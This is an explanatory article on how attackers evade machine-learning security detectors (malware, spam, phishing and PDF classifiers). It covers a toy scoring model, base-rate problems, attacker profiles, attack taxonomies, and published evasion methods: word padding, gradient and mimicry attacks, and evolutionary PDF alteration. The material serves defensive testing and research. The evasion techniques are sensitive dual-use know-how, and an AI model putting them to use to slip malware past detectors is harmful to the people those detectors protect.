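# How adversaries attack learned security classifiers: crafted inputs, implementation bugs and model opacity

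## What a learned security classifier is and where it can be attacked

A learned security classifier is a program that uses a model trained on labelled examples to decide whether a file, message, web page or network flow is malicious or benign. Older tools rely on rules that a person wrote. The model and the software that runs it together make up the detector. Mail services, antivirus products and network monitors all use these detectors.

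Musser and Garriott (2021), in *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, date the first work on learned malware detection to 1996, when IBM researchers began trying neural networks on viruses that infect a computer's start-up instructions. Spam filters began using machine learning in the early 2000s. Earlier filters blocked known bad senders and messages with words such as "free", along with a good deal of legitimate mail. Antivirus products looked for signatures, byte sequences copied from known malware, which fail against malware that changes its own code each time it spreads. A learned model can detect what such variants have in common. Most antivirus products still use signatures alongside learned models.

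Unlike most other uses of machine learning, security has real opponents. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2020) points out that few people have a reason to fool an image classifier, whereas a ransomware developer collects no ransom unless the ransomware gets past the antivirus product. Evasion means getting a detector already in use to label a malicious item benign.

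### One attachment on its way through a scanner

When someone attaches a Windows program to an email, the scanner's parser identifies the file's headers, its sections of code and data, the system functions it calls and its readable text. Documents need more work. According to Google's *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020), Gmail's document scanner has a separate analyser for each file type. The analyser parses the document, extracts macros (small programs embedded in it), undoes attempts to disguise the content and then computes features. Gmail's malware scanning as a whole handled more than 300 billion attachments a week at the time.

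A feature is a measured property of the item, expressed as a number. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset covering 3.2 million files, describes each Windows program with 2,568 numbers. Some record the file's size and how random its bytes look. Others record matches against 76 strings or string patterns, or details of the digital signature. Another 88 track errors and warnings from the parser, because malicious files often fail to parse cleanly. The model receives only these numbers, so nothing later in the chain can recover what the parser missed.

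Many detectors then normalise the features, rescaling them so that a file size in the millions does not outweigh a yes-or-no property. The model combines the results into a score. If the score exceeds a preset threshold, the detector labels the file malicious, and the service blocks the message, quarantines it or alerts a human analyst. Which of these actions to automate is a matter of judgement. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, David Martinez of MIT Lincoln Laboratory proposed deciding by confidence and consequence. Under his proposal, a machine can handle spam filtering, where confidence is high and a mistake does little harm, but a person should decide when confidence is low and a mistake could do serious harm.

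Large services chain several detectors together, because running the most advanced scanner over every file would be too slow and too expensive. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gmail does this. After a quick signature check, file-type routers, including a neural network called Magika, send the attachment to a scanner that specialises in, say, PDFs or Windows programs. Gmail also applies rules about file extensions, and refuses a file named sample.exe outright. A malicious file sent to the wrong scanner is never checked by the model trained to catch it. Nasr and colleagues removed the extension from a malicious PDF, altered the file so that the routers no longer recognised it as a PDF, and delivered it to a second Gmail account of their own without having to fool the PDF scanner. Google has since deployed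 a defence.

### A toy detector

Real models are too large to follow by hand, so a detector with three features will stand in for them:

| Feature | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption calls (E) | 1 if the program calls encryption functions, otherwise 0 | +2.0 |
| Packed code (P) | 1 if the code is compressed or scrambled until it runs, otherwise 0 | +1.5 |
| Ordinary strings (S) | count of strings typical of ordinary software, such as menu labels | −0.1 each |

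The model adds up the weighted features and a constant of −1.5, called the bias, which is the score of a file with none of the three:

score = 2.0 × E + 1.5 × P − 0.1 × S − 1.5

The detector flags any file that scores above the threshold of 0. A file with encryption calls, packed code and no ordinary strings scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 2.0, so the detector flags it. A word processor that can encrypt documents, is not packed and contains 40 ordinary strings scores 2.0 − 4.0 − 1.5 = −3.5 and passes.

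A small backup tool that encrypts files, is not packed and contains only three ordinary strings scores 2.0 − 0.3 − 1.5 = 0.2, so the detector flags it. The detector is working as designed, because it uses only these three measurements, and on them the tool looks more like ransomware than like a word processor.

The weights are invented, and a deployed model is more likely to be a neural network or a large collection of decision trees than a single sum. It would still compute a score from features and compare that score with a threshold.

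### Why error rates bind

Flagging the backup tool is a false positive. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that a detector wrongly flags. Even rates that look tiny matter a great deal, because nearly everything a detector examines is benign.

Suppose a mail service receives 1,000,000 attachments a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious attachments and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones.

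| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,989 | 998,011 | 1,000,000 |

So the detector produces 990 true alerts and 999 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 990 / 1,989, or 49.8%. Overall accuracy does not show this. The detector labels 99.90% of attachments correctly, but so would a detector that passed everything, which would make 1,000 mistakes a day compared with 1,009. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) even calls accuracy irrelevant in security, because it counts a correctly ignored harmless item as equal to a caught attack.

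The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a low false-positive rate makes alerts trustworthy, whatever the base rate, which is the share of items that really are malicious. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only around 2% are real. Twenty years later, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) surveyed researchers who had written leading papers in the field, and 77% of those who replied agreed that the fallacy is common in security research.

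Alerts also take time to review. Erbacher uses a figure of 12 alerts per analyst per hour. At that rate, the mail service's 1,989 daily alerts take about 166 hours, or roughly 21 eight-hour shifts, and analysts spend half of that time on harmless files.

Raising the threshold cuts false alerts but lets more malware through. If a higher threshold brought the false-positive rate down to 0.01% and detection down to 90%, the service would raise about 100 false alerts a day instead of 999, and would deliver 100 malicious files instead of 10. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they traced to the base rate. They concluded that it is still better to have analysts sift false alarms than to miss an attack. But Axelsson,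 drawing on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and the like, expected most people to lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false, though he knew of no experiments on intrusion detection itself.

The advice to tolerate false alarms depends on having analysts to review them. A mail scanner mostly acts without review, so its false positives can block legitimate messages, such as invoices. Its operator therefore has little room to lower the detection threshold to catch evasive files, and an attacker only needs to get a file's score below that threshold.

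### Three routes to a wrong verdict

An attacker can target the learned function, the rule that training produced for turning features into a score. The attacker does this with a crafted input, also called an adversarial example, which is an item altered on purpose so that a correctly running model misjudges it. Each ordinary string added lowers the toy detector's score by 0.1, so adding such strings is the obvious alteration. Rosenberg and colleagues note that appending printable strings to the end of a Windows program is much easier than adding system calls to it. They also stress that the malware must still work after the alteration, a constraint that someone altering a photograph does not face.

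The code that carries out the learned function is a separate target. An implementation bug is a fault in the code that parses inputs, computes features, or loads or runs the model. Suppose a malformed header makes the toy detector's parser stop before it reaches the encryption calls. E becomes 0, the score falls from 2.0 to 0.0, and the file passes even though the model's weights have not changed. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) looked for such bugs in every component from feature extraction to the stored model. They argue that bugs can give an attacker more than crafted inputs do, because the attack need not depend on what the model learned and one malicious file may corrupt the program's data about other people's files. They assume that the attacker has the program's source code, which is realistic for open-source libraries but less so for commercial products.

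The last weakness is opacity, which means that people cannot see which evidence a model used or where it fails. Opacity is not really an attack in itself, but it can keep an attack working long after somebody should have noticed. Detectors have blind spots, which are classes of malicious inputs that they reliably miss. A miss is usually a silent failure, in which the detector gives a wrong verdict without a crash, error or alert. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, had detected at first. When VirusTotal scanned the files again at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each of them. This shows that a file can get past all of the products at once, but they also use signatures and hand-written rules, so the number does not measure learned models alone.

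A wrong verdict is caused by a bug if patching the code would correct it without changing the weights. If the code does what its designers intended and only retraining or better features would help, the cause is a weakness in the learned function.

The test does not settle every case. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine a 100-megabyte program with malicious code hidden near its end, and a model that reads only a clipped version of the file. The model receives the same input as it would for the clean program, so no choice of weights can separate the two, even though the clipping is a design decision and not a bug in the code. Retraining can also make a bug less useful to attackers. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Washington University told the National Academies workshop about an attack his team built on a feature-extraction bug in one implementation of PDFRate, a detector of malicious PDFs. A model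 retrained on PDFs from an automated evasion tool failed against the attack, but a model hardened by a different method, which accounted for the few features that malicious PDFs need, resisted it.

The three routes concern a detector whose training is finished, so they leave out poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data that the model learns from. Axelsson warned that an intruder could gradually train a self-learning monitor to accept his behaviour as normal. At the same workshop, Wenke Lee of the Georgia Institute of Technology described how his team misled a model for detecting worms, which are programs that spread themselves across networks, by sending fake network traffic alongside a real attack. Stevens and colleagues also count exploiting a bug in the training phase as poisoning. Defending against poisoning requires control over where training data comes from and who can add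 to it.

### Two meanings of "black box"

Writers on security use "black box" in two ways, often without saying which.

An attacker with black-box access can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model. White-box access means full knowledge of the model, its features and its parameters. Formal descriptions of attackers distinguish more levels of access. When Nasr and colleagues tested Gmail, the public release of Magika had the same parameters as the production version, so anyone who downloaded it had white-box access to that part of Gmail's scanner. Google has since changed the production version.

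The other meaning concerns the people who rely on the detector. Arp and colleagues write that security practitioners typically apply machine learning "as a black box", and so often fail to notice false associations in the model. Their example is an intrusion detector trained on data in which most attacks come from one region of the network. The model may learn to recognise a range of addresses instead of learning anything about attacks. It would then do very well in tests but miss attacks from elsewhere.

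A detector can be closed in one of these senses and open in the other. If a company keeps the toy detector's three weights secret, outsiders have only black-box access, but any employee can see why a file scored 2.0. Anybody could download Magika's weights, but a person can't read a neural network's weights as reasons for its verdicts. A commercial scanner may be closed to its customers in both senses, so that they can't inspect the model or tell from its verdicts what it relies on. Keeping the model secret makes white-box attacks harder but doesn't help those customers find its blind spots.

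## Describing the attacker before testing

In a 2020 malware-evasion contest, the winning detector stopped 77% of the altered programs that contestants sent against it. It stopped none of the 50 programs from the winning attack team, which had hidden each piece of malware inside another program. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports both results. Because they come from the same detector, a figure such as 77% means little without a description of the attacker.

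The toy detector shows why. A packed program that calls encryption functions and contains no ordinary strings scores 2.0. If the program is ransomware, the attacker can't remove the encryption calls without breaking it. An attacker who can add at most ten ordinary strings can lower the score only to 1.0, and the detector still flags the file. An attacker who can also unpack the code lowers the score to 0.5 by doing so, and then needs only five strings to reach 0.0 and pass.

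A test can also assume too strong an attacker. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines a published attack on a detector of improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to open one patient's record and makes other requests to cover it up. When the attacker could see the whole access log, the attack succeeded for 77% of the target requests and 100% of the covering requests, compared with 70% and 25% when the attacker could see only part of it. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that 30% of a week's log is 24,749 requests, and that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. One patient may generate several requests, so 140 is probably too low, but it would have to be more than 100 times too low for the attack to be realistic. The attack also assumes that the doctor has full details of the detection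 model, and anyone with that much access to the hospital's systems could probably bypass the detector altogether.

### What to write down

An attacker profile needs at least a goal, a state of knowledge, a kind of access and a budget.

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. Getting one ransomware file into one company's mail is a different task from getting 10,000 copies past the same scanner, because the second attacker needs many variants that don't resemble each other.

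A description of the attacker's knowledge should cover every component of the system. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the model perfectly, but knows nothing about how its inputs are prepared, has only limited knowledge of the system. They would drop the terms "white-box" and "black-box", which researchers use inconsistently, and say instead that the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of a named component. Some researchers count the training data as part of white-box knowledge and others don't, and one paper's "gray-box" attacker matches another's "white-box" attacker.

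Access covers what the attacker can submit, what they can change and what the detector returns. An attacker who sees a score of 0.5 can tell that unpacking the code helped, which they couldn't tell if the detector returned only "blocked".

The attacker's budget includes working time and skill as well as money and the number of attempts. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found that 27% didn't mention cost.

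### Three ways to classify attacks

The oldest of the three schemes comes from Marco Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, restate it with three axes:

- Influence: a causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and sends inputs to the finished detector.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets malicious items through. An availability attack causes so many errors that the detector becomes useless. A privacy attack extracts confidential information, and the group added this category later.
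- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one item or a few, while an indiscriminate attacker is content with any miss.

Huang and colleagues observed that spammers' known attacks tended to be exploratory integrity attacks, in which the spammer disguises suspicious words or adds innocent ones. They also tested a causative availability attack, putting messages full of common words into a spam filter's training data so that it began to block legitimate mail. A user might then switch the filter off and see the spam.

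These axes describe what an attack does but capture little about how much the attacker knows. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) adds four dimensions that describe the attacker. F is the set of features the attacker knows, A is what the attacker knows about the learning algorithm, and I is the set of labelled training examples (instances) available to the attacker. L, for leverage, is the set of features the attacker can change.

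The distinction between F and L matters in the toy detector. An attacker who doesn't know that ordinary strings count may unpack the ransomware, reach 0.5 and give up. Another may know all three features but still get stuck at 0.5 because their tool can only unpack code. Publishing the feature list would help only the first attacker. Suciu and colleagues note that security companies often keep their features secret rather than their algorithms. The researchers also tested an existing evasion attack under limits based on these dimensions and found it less effective than earlier work had suggested.

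The current reference scheme is AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are again availability, integrity and privacy. The scheme lists six capabilities. Four are control of the training data, the model, the test-time inputs and the source code, and the fifth is the ability to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on attackers who can't choose the labels of training examples.

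None of the three schemes is organised around crafted inputs, implementation bugs and opacity, but their definitions imply the following:

| Scheme | Crafted input | Implementation bug | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno's axes | Exploratory integrity attack | Same category as a crafted input if it hides a file; no clear category for a crash | Probing a closed detector is exploratory; the owner's own ignorance has no place |
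| FAIL | Covered in detail by F, A, I and L | No entry for the software | F, A and I describe what an outsider lacks; the owner's ignorance has no place |
| NIST | Evasion, a type of integrity violation | Mostly outside its scope | Copying a closed model is "model extraction", a privacy attack; the owner's ignorance is not an attack class |

All three handle bugs badly. Barreno's axes put a malformed header that makes the parser miss the encryption calls in the same category as 20 added strings, although the first needs a code patch and the second needs a better model. In FAIL, the header could only appear as an ability to change E from 1 to 0, which is misleading because the ransomware still encrypts files. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly leave attacks that resemble traditional cybersecurity attacks to other taxonomies. Their "source code control" covers an attacker who changes the code,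 not one who finds a fault already in it. This boundary is reasonable for a work on machine learning, but a tester who used the taxonomy as a checklist would not examine the parser.

### A profile for the mail scanner

Suppose the mail service with a million attachments a day accepts Windows programs and uses a public model as its file-type router. The numbers are made up, and a real operator would set them from its own logs and past incidents.

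| Entry | Attacker |
|---|---|
| Goal | Deliver one working ransomware program to any inbox at a particular company |
| Knowledge of the router | Perfect, because anyone can download the model |
| Knowledge of the parser | Has the source code of the open-source library, but doesn't know which version the service runs |
| Knowledge of the model | Guesses the features from public datasets; doesn't know the weights, threshold or training files |
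| Access | Sends attachments to accounts opened on the same service and sees whether they arrive; sees no score or reason, and can't alter training data |
| Possible changes | Can add strings, pack or unpack code and malform headers; can't remove the encryption calls |
| Budget | One person who knows Windows file formats, ten working days and 300 test messages |
| Success | The program arrives and still encrypts files on an isolated test machine |

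The parser has its own row because none of the three schemes has one for it. The limit of 300 messages could also determine the result. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so an attacker who would succeed with 1,000 may run out of attempts at 300.

If a tester working to this attacker profile gets 3 of 20 ransomware programs past the detector, the operator can use that result. Reporting only that "the detector is 85% robust" would leave out the test conditions that produced the figure.

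The operator can then repeat the test with one entry changed, such as giving the tester the weights and threshold. If deliveries rise from 3 to 20, the detector's protection came mainly from secrecy and would be lost in a leak. Vassilev and colleagues give testing against the worst case as the main reason to study white-box attacks. Eykholt and colleagues object that such tests usually isolate the model from the system around it, which leaves out monitoring that would catch a burst of strange attachments. The operator can address both concerns by giving the tester the model's details while leaving the rest of the mail service switched on.

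### What real attackers do

A profile should also reflect how people attack detectors in practice, but there is little evidence about this. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low counts are weak evidence that attacks are rare, because victims usually don't notice a successful evasion and so can't report it.

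They also present three cases from industry. The first is Facebook's defence against spam, which has four layers that a spammer has to get past. The first layer detects bots and scripts, the second checks whether an account is fake or stolen, and the third detects behaviour unlike an ordinary user's, such as posting very fast. Only the last examines the content itself, and the deep learning models that researchers usually attack are mostly used there. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower limit on how often it can post. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. An attacker who needs thousands of quick, consistent answers from the content model is therefore unlikely to get them. However, a Meta employee helped write this description of the design,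 and it gives no figures for how much spam gets past all four layers.

The second case is a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to examine logos, layout and login forms. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages, marked 9,174 as uncertain and sent those to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of the uncertain pages to look for possible adversarial examples, concentrating on the 40 sites that phishers imitated most. They stopped once they had 100 candidates, after looking at about 4,600 screenshots. The pages they discarded looked unlike anything in the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

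The tricks on the 100 pages were simple. Attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, used cropping on 20 and left out the company name on 16. Including tricks not listed here, the total is 147, so some pages used more than one. None of them requires a gradient, the calculation that shows which small change to an input would shift a model's score fastest. Phishers have used similar methods for decades to defeat software that reads text from images.

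This is the most direct evidence of the three, but it can't show how common evasion is, because the researchers chose to stop at 100 pages. It also covers only pages the detector was unsure about. If an attacker had calculated changes that made the detector confidently label a page benign, no analyst would have received that page. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out gradient methods even for these 100 pages. Vassilev and colleagues later describe all 100 as "adversarial examples", which is a stronger claim than the original finding.

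In the third case, a 2021 contest, entrants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a probability, and a page had to score below 0.1 to count as an evasion. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector:

| Final rank | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 42 |
| 2 | 343 | 41 |
| 3 | 608 | 12 |
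| 4 | 9,982 | 42 |

The ranking favored entrants who used fewer queries, but Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries misses much of what an attack requires. The winning pair saved queries by using detailed knowledge of web pages, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished a month earlier. The fourth team probably automated its attack and spent little human effort. Elapsed days are also a poor measure of effort, because the winners made no submission until day 31 and nobody recorded how many hours they worked. The contest also had a public leaderboard and gave entrants exact scores, neither of which a criminal attacking a mail scanner can expect.

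The effort an attack takes also depends on its scale. In a 2022 Twitter discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that calculating an adversarial example takes less effort than building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable mark in common. He bet that if someone used most published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours. Nobody in the discussion tested that bet, and it concerns attackers who work in bulk, whereas the attacker in the mail scanner's profile needs to deliver only one program.

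Vassilev and colleagues add a few real cases in their NIST taxonomy. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, which checks identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. These attackers, too, mostly chose simple methods. The taxonomy's examples of malware and mail-filter evasion are demonstrations by researchers. Its cases of evasion by real criminals date from 2020 to 2022, so they are a poor guide to the resources an attack needs now.

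Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*, another work with that title. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. One analyst worried more about targeted phishing and ordinary malware, and said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". People with so little knowledge of these attacks would have had trouble recognising one, so the interviews can reveal what defenders worry about but not what they have failed to notice. The sample also left out start-ups and came mostly from the United States and Europe.

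The interviewers asked each organisation which attack would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, perhaps because they remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted within a day in 2016. Six chose model theft and two chose adversarial examples. (The published answers add up to 29, although there were only 28 organisations.) Nobody chose attacks on software dependencies, the outside libraries a detector relies on. That may reflect misplaced confidence, because many of the security analysts assumed that platforms such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against adversarial manipulation.

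## How crafted inputs evade a detector

Once a profile has fixed what an attacker can change and what each change costs, evasion becomes a search problem. The attacker looks for the cheapest change that brings an item's score down to the threshold while the item still does its malicious job. If x stands for the original item's features and x′ for the altered item's, the problem is:

minimise cost(x, x′)
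subject to score(x′) ≤ threshold, and the altered item still works

The toy detector gives a packed ransomware program with no ordinary strings a score of 2.0, and each ordinary string added to the file lowers the score by 0.1. The detector flags only scores above 0, so the file passes once twenty added strings bring its score down to 0. The program never uses these strings, so it encrypts files exactly as before.

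Adding strings may not be the attacker's best option. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) assigns each feature a penalty per unit of change and adds up the penalties. Suppose each added string carries a penalty of 1. Unpacking the code lowers the score by 1.5, as much as 15 strings would, so if the penalty for unpacking is below 15, the attacker does better to unpack the code and add only five strings.

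### Good words in spam

Researchers first studied this problem in spam filtering. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a history of the field, dates its beginning to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004). The target was naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam filters. It scores each word by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, then adds the scores. A word ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam lowers the total by about 2.3.

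The spammer needs changes whose combined effect at least closes the gap between the message's total and the threshold, with the least effort. When changes differ in effect and effort, this is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly but easy to approximate. If every added word takes the same effort, the spammer can add words in order, starting with the most innocent, until the gap is closed.

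In the experiment, the spammer gained 20 units for each message that got through and lost 1 unit for each word changed, so changing up to 20 words was worthwhile. The test mail came from a linguistics mailing list and included 481 spam messages. At the setting that caught the most spam, the filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack. It missed all 481 once the spammer added words, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms. These figures are for a spammer who knows every probability in the filter, an assumption Lowd and Meek considered unrealistic.

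Dalvi and colleagues let a spammer and a filter adapt to each other over many rounds, and their strategies never stabilized. Once the spammer used a word heavily, the filter stopped treating it as a sign of legitimate email. The spammer then dropped the word, and the filter began to treat it as one again.

Real spammers had to guess which words would help. Biggio and Roli describe a different trick that spammers found in 2005, which was to put the whole message into an attached image, where a text filter had no words to count. After such mail surged in 2006 and 2007, defenders began matching known spam images and extracting text from suspicious ones, and spammers responded by covering the images with random noise. A search over word changes would never have found the image trick. The formula gives only the easiest of the changes that the analyst thought to include, so a filter that is safe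 against all of them can still fail against a change the analyst left out.

### Following the gradient

The toy detector and naive Bayes both add up a fixed contribution from each feature, so an attacker can rank the possible changes once and make them in that order. In a non-linear model, the effect of a change depends on what the file already contains.

Suppose the toy detector gave less and less credit for each further string:

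score = 2.0 × E + 1.5 × P − 3 × S / (S + 20) − 1.5

The first string now lowers the ransomware's score by 0.14, but the 40th lowers it by less than 0.02, so the attacker needs 40 strings instead of 20 to reach 0.0. If the 3 in the formula were 1.5, the score would never fall below 0.5, however many strings the attacker added. The attacker would have to unpack the code first and could then reach 0.0 with ten strings.

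A person can see this from the formula when there are three features, but with thousands the attacker needs the gradient, which lists how fast the score rises as each feature increases. For the original toy detector, the list is always 2.0, 1.5 and −0.1. In the non-linear version, the last number is −0.15 when the file has no ordinary strings and about −0.04 when it has 20. The attacker can lower the score by increasing features with negative numbers and decreasing those with positive ones. For a small step of a given length, moving in the exact opposite direction to the gradient lowers the score most. The attacker takes a step, recalculates the gradient and takes another.

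Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they first presented in 2013, turned this into a general attack. They fixed a budget and looked for the lowest score within it. Their reason was that a defender can catch a file that only just passes by moving the threshold slightly. The attack solves:

minimise F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ / n) × Σ k((x − xᵢ) / h)
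subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x⁰ and x | The features of the original malicious file and of the altered one |
| ĝ(x) | The detector's score, or the attacker's estimate of it |
| d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max | The budget: a limit on how far the altered file may differ from the original |
| xᵢ and n | The benign files the attacker has collected, and how many there are |
| k and h | A measure of closeness that is 1 when x matches a benign file and falls towards 0 with distance; h sets how quickly it falls |
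| λ | How much weight the attack puts on resembling benign files |

The first part of F lowers the score and the second, which the researchers call mimicry, pulls the file towards known benign files. Mimicry helps where the score is a poor guide. A model has little training data far from ordinary files, so an attacker's estimate of the score is unreliable there. The gradient can also almost vanish. If a neural network uses the usual sigmoid function to keep its output g between 0 and 1, every number in its gradient is multiplied by g × (1 − g). That factor is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.001 at 0.999. The score's gradient therefore gives the attacker little direction when the network rates a file as almost certainly malicious, but mimicry still pulls the file towards benign ones.

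Biggio and colleagues tried the attack on PDF malware detectors that counted about 100 keywords, the labels that identify the type of each object in the document. They used 500 malicious and 500 benign files, set the false-positive rate at 0.5% and let the attacker add up to 50 keywords but remove none. A linear support vector machine, which is a weighted sum like the toy detector, missed almost every malicious file after five to ten additions. The attack mostly raised the count of one keyword to the maximum allowed, then moved on to the next.

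Neural networks seemed much more robust at first, because the gradient of the score was so flat that the attack stopped after a few steps. Adding mimicry made the attack succeed far more often against them, which showed that the apparent robustness came from a weakness in the attack. A tester who stopped at the first result would have recommended the neural network for the wrong reason. Mimicry made the attack on the linear model slightly less effective, because it led the attacker along a less direct path. An attacker who could not see the model and trained a substitute on 100 files did almost as well as one with full knowledge.

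*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, credits this experiment with first showing that attackers can evade non-linear malware detectors, which earlier work had reported to be resistant.

### From feature values to a working file

Biggio and colleagues changed keyword counts but did not build the altered PDFs. They argued that building them would be easy because the PDF format lets anyone append new objects to a document, but the equivalent step is not easy for most software.

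An attacker can change any pixel in a photograph independently and still have a photograph, but a program's features can't be changed so freely. Many different programs contain 21 ordinary strings, so a target value of 21 doesn't determine what the attacker should write, and some combinations of feature values belong to no working program. The calculation that turns a program into features usually can't be inverted or differentiated. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) describe this as the inverse feature-mapping problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They call the set of real files the problem space and the set of feature values the feature space, and list four constraints that an attack on real files has to meet.

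The attacker needs available transformations, meaning alterations that a tool can make automatically. Adding strings is one, and removing encryption calls from ransomware isn't.

The altered file must also keep its behaviour. No general method can decide whether two programs do the same thing, so Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved behaviour as passing a chosen set of tests. An evasion result is therefore only as reliable as those tests. If the only test is that the program starts, ransomware that evades the detector counts as a success even if it can no longer encrypt files.

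Plausibility means that the file looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Twenty-one menu labels in a program without a menu might make an analyst suspicious. How much plausibility matters depends on where the detector is used. If a mail scanner passes a file automatically, an analyst may never open it, but the recipient still has to be willing to run it.

Finally, the alteration has to survive preprocessing, the steps that clean or simplify a file before the model scores it. If the scanner deleted strings that no code refers to, the score would return to 2.0 and the toy attack would fail. Preprocessing can also help attackers, as in attacks on image scaling.

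Meeting these constraints often changes features that the attacker didn't intend to change. Suppose the attacker has already unpacked the ransomware, which now scores 0.5, and copies a spelling checker from a word processor to gain its 12 ordinary strings. On paper the score falls to −0.7. But if the spelling checker's code is itself packed, P goes back to 1 and the score becomes 0.8, which is worse than before. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. In their notation, the altered file has the features

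x + δ + η

where x is the original, δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effect. Side effects can raise or lower the score, and the attacker usually can't calculate them without building the file.

Two theorems connect the feature values to the files. If no permitted change to the features brings the score below the threshold, no real file can evade the detector. If some permitted change does, a real file can evade it too, but this second theorem holds only if the attacker can produce a valid file for every permitted change, which is roughly true of images and rarely true of software. An attacker limited to ten added strings can't get the packed ransomware below 1.0, so by the first theorem a tester doesn't need to build and run any files for that attacker. This conclusion fails if the list of permitted changes leaves out something attackers can do.

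### Altering real PDFs

A PDF detector called Hidost illustrates that risk. Its designers reported that under the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack", the number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. That attack could add objects to a PDF but not delete any.

In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) altered actual PDFs and checked each result. They attacked Hidost, whose features record which paths exist in a PDF's internal tree of objects, and a published imitation of PDFRate, which uses properties such as object counts and positions. PDFRate's score is the share of its decision trees that vote "malicious". This score changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so they used a method modelled on evolution.

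The attack program made 48 variants of each malicious PDF by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing objects, using material from three benign documents. The detector scored each variant. A sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, then opened the variant in an old version of Acrobat Reader and recorded which web addresses the file tried to contact. The program discarded variants that no longer behaved like the original. It built each new generation from the most promising survivors, for up to 20 generations, and reused sequences of changes that had worked on earlier files.

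It found a working variant that evaded the detector for every one of the 500 PDFs, against both detectors:

| | PDFRate imitation | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| PDFs with at least one evading variant | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Evading variants in total | 16,985 | 2,859 |
| Average time per PDF on one desktop computer | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| PDFs whose variants also evaded the other detector | 2 | 388 |

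Running files in the sandbox took most of the time. Of the variants that evaded Hidost, 2,098 involved deleting something, which the designers' earlier test had not allowed. The other 761 only added features, so that test had also missed attacks that its own rules permitted.

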